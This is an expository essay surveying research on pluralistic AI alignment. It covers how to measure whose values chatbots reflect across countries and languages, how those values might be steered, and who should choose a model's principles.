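A company that offers one chatbot in a hundred countries has to decide how the chatbot should answer when its users disagree. Measuring whose values the model holds shows what the company would have to change to carry out its decision, but doesn't determine what that decision should be.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms of pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve people whose values differ. Suppose a user asks whether a grown son should live with his parents until he marries. A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers. (The Overton window is the range of ideas the public accepts at a given time.) A model with steerable pluralism answers from whatever perspective the user names, such as that of a devout Catholic.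 A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If the population is Brazilians and 60 per cent of them would say yes, the model says yes 60 per cent of the time.

| Form | What a test must show | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The reply covers the reasonable answers | The model's default |
| Steerable | The reply fits the named perspective | Imitation |
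| Distributional | The answers have the same frequencies as the population's | The default, or imitation if the prompt names the population |

The effect of language matters for all three definitions, since a model might cover the range of views in English but not in Hindi. Sorensen and colleagues think one model may be unable to satisfy all three, and they do not say to whom a model should be aligned.

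### How much of the range do models cover?

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people who matched the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person wrote a view on three of 60 contested questions, rated from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented it, and voted on other people's statements. The researchers used the votes to group people who agreed with one another. They counted a group's viewpoint as covered if its members gave the reply an average rating of at least 4:

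coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

A question about gun control produced six viewpoints. A reply that represented only the call for stricter laws, held by about 61 per cent of participants, and a mixed position, held by about 5 per cent, would cover two of the six, for an unweighted score of 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it raises the score to 0.66. The unweighted score treats leaving out a rare view as being as serious as leaving out a common one.

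The eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Pooling the best replies from all eight would have raised the score only to 0.69. The weighted scores averaged 0.48, while replies that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52. The standard is strict, because a reply can state a view accurately and still leave the people who hold it feeling poorly represented.

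Other studies also find gaps in the viewpoints models present. *POW* (2025) reports that most models seemed unable or unwilling to argue for authoritarian-left or liberal-right positions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* finds that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user reveals a belief. People usually reveal one when they ask for advice, so a mother who writes that she disapproves of her son's engagement may get fewer arguments in its favour.

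Training might help. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to include several perspectives in its reply. But someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a poor choice can give a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one.

Little of this research compares societies. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works and found none that tested Overton pluralism against the views of particular countries or social groups. A model could therefore score well on the American questions and still omit what most Jordanians think.

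### Steering a model and matching a population

Naming a country in the prompt often brings only small gains in accuracy, but further training may work better. *PLURAL* (2026) turned answers from national surveys into about 500,000 synthetic preference examples representing people in 20 countries. Training on them reduced the average error in matching a country's survey profile by up to 27.7 per cent compared with strong alternatives. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' replies more representative of their national values. That is encouraging, although people may misjudge their compatriots' values.

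Matching a whole distribution of answers is harder, partly because post-training tends to make answers more uniform. Sorensen and colleagues compared older models, before and after post-training, with survey respondents, using a distance that is 0 when two sets of answers have the same frequencies. For Gemma 7B, the distance from Japan rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and from the United States from 0.36 to 0.52. The two countries were 0.26 apart, so the post-trained model was about twice as far from either country as they were from each other.

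*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gives a more favourable account of this loss of variety. It finds that post-training mostly removes irrelevant and unhelpful material and combines several possible answers into one longer reply. This could explain the loss on open questions, but not on multiple-choice surveys, where a reply contains only one option.

Even a perfect match with a national distribution can conceal large errors. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example with two groups of equal size:

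| Share choosing option A | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% |
| Second group | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% |

The model matches the national figure exactly but is badly wrong about both groups. If the groups were men and women, a company that checked only the national figure would not notice either error.

### From what people do to what a model should do

None of these measurements shows how a model ought to behave. Consider this argument:

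1. Students in Muscat often paid to punish people who had contributed to the common pool.
2. A model should behave as people in its user's society do.
3. Therefore, a model acting for a user in Muscat should punish contributors.

The experiments support only the first statement. The second is a moral claim, which more field sites could not establish. Likewise, villagers on Yasawa gave little weight to intentions, but that does not show that a model should recommend the same penalty for an accident as for a deliberate wrong. A model's resemblance to Danes does not show that something is wrong with it either, so anyone who wants to move it towards the world average also needs a moral reason.

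Even someone who wants a model to respect local custom might not want it to copy local behaviour, because people do not always approve of what they do. In dictator games, people give away well under half on average, yet British participants in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* rated an equal split as the most appropriate. A model that copied people's behaviour would give less than they think is right.

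A model can still use the field results to predict consequences without adopting the habits of the people studied. For example, if a housing association in Athens asks whether to let members fine neighbours who skip the cleaning rota, a model could mention that punishment raised contributions among students in Boston but not among those in Athens.

Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. They argue that a model that estimates public opinion should reproduce the real frequency of each view, while a tool for public debate may deliberately give neglected arguments more space.

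### Should a model follow local norms?

One reason to follow local norms is that they affect the consequences of advice. A woman in Dhaka who defies her parents may lose more than a woman in Stockholm who does, so the same advice could be sound for one and reckless for the other. Pourdavood makes this argument about Claude, and adds that helping people deal with their circumstances does not require endorsing harmful practices. This supports treating local norms as facts about the user's situation, which is a weaker requirement than adopting them as the model's own standard.

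The stronger demand raises the question of whose norms count as local. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, such as travel recommendations, participants chose among replies that expressed opposing values, a balanced reply and an ordinary one from Llama 3.3. The researchers placed each person on the two axes of the cultural map used in the survey studies. In every country, the typical person was near the middle, but substantial numbers fell in each quarter of the map.

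Some of that spread is noise. Each person saw only 20 requests, about 14 of which concerned the two axes, so someone choosing at random could easily have looked traditional. But the English replies of 21 models fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive quarter, and the area they covered included only 41 per cent of people's preferences. A model fitted to the Indian average would misjudge many Indians, as current models already misjudge many Americans. People may also consult a chatbot because they disagree with those around them.

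### Should some values hold everywhere?

In the World Values Survey, 91 per cent of New Zealanders but 23 per cent of people in Tajikistan said it is never justified for a man to beat his wife. A model that followed the Tajik majority would say it is sometimes justified. People who want a model to hold some values everywhere can cite cases like this. Human rights declarations are an obvious source for such values.

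Zhou and colleagues tested whether cultural fit and human rights conflict in practice. They gave survey questions to five models and had GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judge whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. The table shows results for two of these documents, along with how strongly each model's answers resembled those of Western countries (1 is the strongest possible relationship).

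| Model | Resemblance to Western countries | Violations, Universal Declaration | Violations, Southeast Asian declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models with less Western values were more likely to violate human rights. BLOOM, for example, agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. But the pattern is weak. GPT-3.5, the most Western model, did about as well as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and the worst of any model under the Southeast Asian declaration. GPT-4's low violation rates may reflect its ability or its post-training rather than its Western values.

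The judges also counted some factual claims as violations. They flagged GPT-4 and BLOOM for answering that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running for office, an answer that describes an abuse without approving of it. When two of the researchers checked a sample of answers, they agreed on 88 per cent. They disagreed mainly about gender equality and discrimination, the topics on which a company would most need to distinguish rights from cultural preferences.

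The study is therefore poor evidence that making a model less Western makes it worse on human rights. The two goals can still conflict, because no model can both match the majority view in Tajikistan and reject wife-beating in every case. A company can choose to reject wife-beating without any statistics about models.

### Who writes the principles?

If a model is to hold some values everywhere, someone has to choose them. Pourdavood argues that Anthropic's constitution may fix one culture's values in place. Its principles draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but a particular group of people selected, interpreted and weighed them. If that group shares the culture that dominates the training text, the principles may strengthen the model's existing leaning toward that culture instead of correcting it. Claude's extreme survey answers fit this argument, but he accepts that they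 do not prove it.

A defender of written principles can reply that people can at least read them and object to them, which nobody outside a company can easily do with the preferences of thousands of anonymous raters. Pourdavood largely agrees, and notes that this transparency made his own study possible. But this is only a partial answer, because people can read a rule without having any say in it.

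Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project, tried to give the public a say in the principles used to train a model. About 1,000 Americans contributed principles through Polis, an online platform for group deliberation. According to Pourdavood, the resulting model showed less measured bias than one trained on principles written by researchers. The project widened the group that chooses the principles only within the United States, and its researchers acknowledged that their sample did not represent the world.

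PRISM, a dataset also published in 2024, links people's profiles to their ratings of replies from 21 models, often in conversations about values. Zhang and colleagues call it the most diverse open dataset of its kind before their own, but when they used it for training, standard methods struggled to teach models to favour traditional values or an emphasis on security. Its varied raters had to choose among similar replies. If a grieving user would like a reply that mentions faith but all the replies are secular, the rating cannot record that preference.

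As a simple remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four replies at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one that emphasised security rose from 30 to 53 per cent. Training on such sets worked better for all the values they tested. They then used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the five countries they surveyed. This is an advance over ratings from one country, but none of the five is in Africa or the Middle East, and a model still writes the replies that people compare.

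Even ideal data would leave open how to combine people's preferences. Sorensen and colleagues describe a jury whose members each score a proposal, and a formula that turns the scores into one number:

welfare = (average of score^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

The setting α determines how much the lowest scores count. At 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as α grows the result approaches the lowest score. (At exactly 1, a separate formula applies.) Suppose ten jurors score two proposed principles:

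| | Nine jurors | Tenth juror | Welfare at α = 0 | Welfare at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle A | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| Principle B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The jury prefers A at one setting of α and B at the other, even though the jurors' scores are the same. If the tenth juror belongs to a religious minority, the choice of α determines whether that minority can block a rule that suits everyone else. Letting the affected people decide therefore requires a moral judgement about how to combine their scores.

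### What do people expect of a model that acts for them?

A company can also ask people how a model should behave on their behalf. One such study, which included the British participants who rated an equal split as most appropriate, surveyed 1,153 people in Britain and 1,505 in the United States. Participants rated how socially appropriate various moves were in the dictator and ultimatum games, both when a person made them and when a model made them for someone. They could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, so the results show what people believe others find appropriate.

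Participants rated the equal split most appropriate whether a person or a model made the division. But they rated eight of the eleven possible splits as less appropriate when a model made them. The gap was largest, at 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, when the other player received 4 pounds out of 10. Participants rated even the equal split lower when a model made it, which suggests that part of their objection was to letting a model decide at all.

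In the ultimatum game, participants found it about as appropriate for a model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to refuse it. They found refusing an offer of more than half more appropriate when a model had made the offer. The researchers suggest that people expect a model not to be too generous with its user's money.

GPT-4o's tendency to give away half fits these expectations better than its acceptance of 1 dollar out of 100, which could lose the person it represents a lot of money. However, most bargaining tests have the model play for itself, so researchers testing how well it serves people should specify whose money it is dividing.

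The researchers call for similar studies outside rich Western countries. People elsewhere might dislike a generous model for other reasons. In parts of New Guinea, where a large gift can create a debt, people might want to know who could later demand repayment.

### How much should answers vary between languages?

Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian, and Anthropic has not decided how much variation of this kind between languages is desirable. Its constitution describes core values such as warmth, caution and honesty, but not how they should vary between languages. The company also does not know what its users want, and says that settling the question would mean weighing the views of each language's speakers.

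A model can reasonably follow a language's conventions for polite forms and the amount of praise, but a flaw in a business plan is just as serious in Hindi as in Russian. If a warmer reply in Hindi leaves out the flaw, the user loses information she may need. Disagreements about values, such as how much a daughter owes her parents, seem harder to handle. Changing the answer with the language would treat all Hindi speakers alike, although the Indian participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues differed widely from one another.

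Anthropic suggests interviewing users about their trust in Claude, their wellbeing and the quality of their decisions, then comparing the results with the values Claude expressed. Such interviews would miss people who don't use Claude but are affected by its advice, such as a daughter whose father asks it whether to let her marry.
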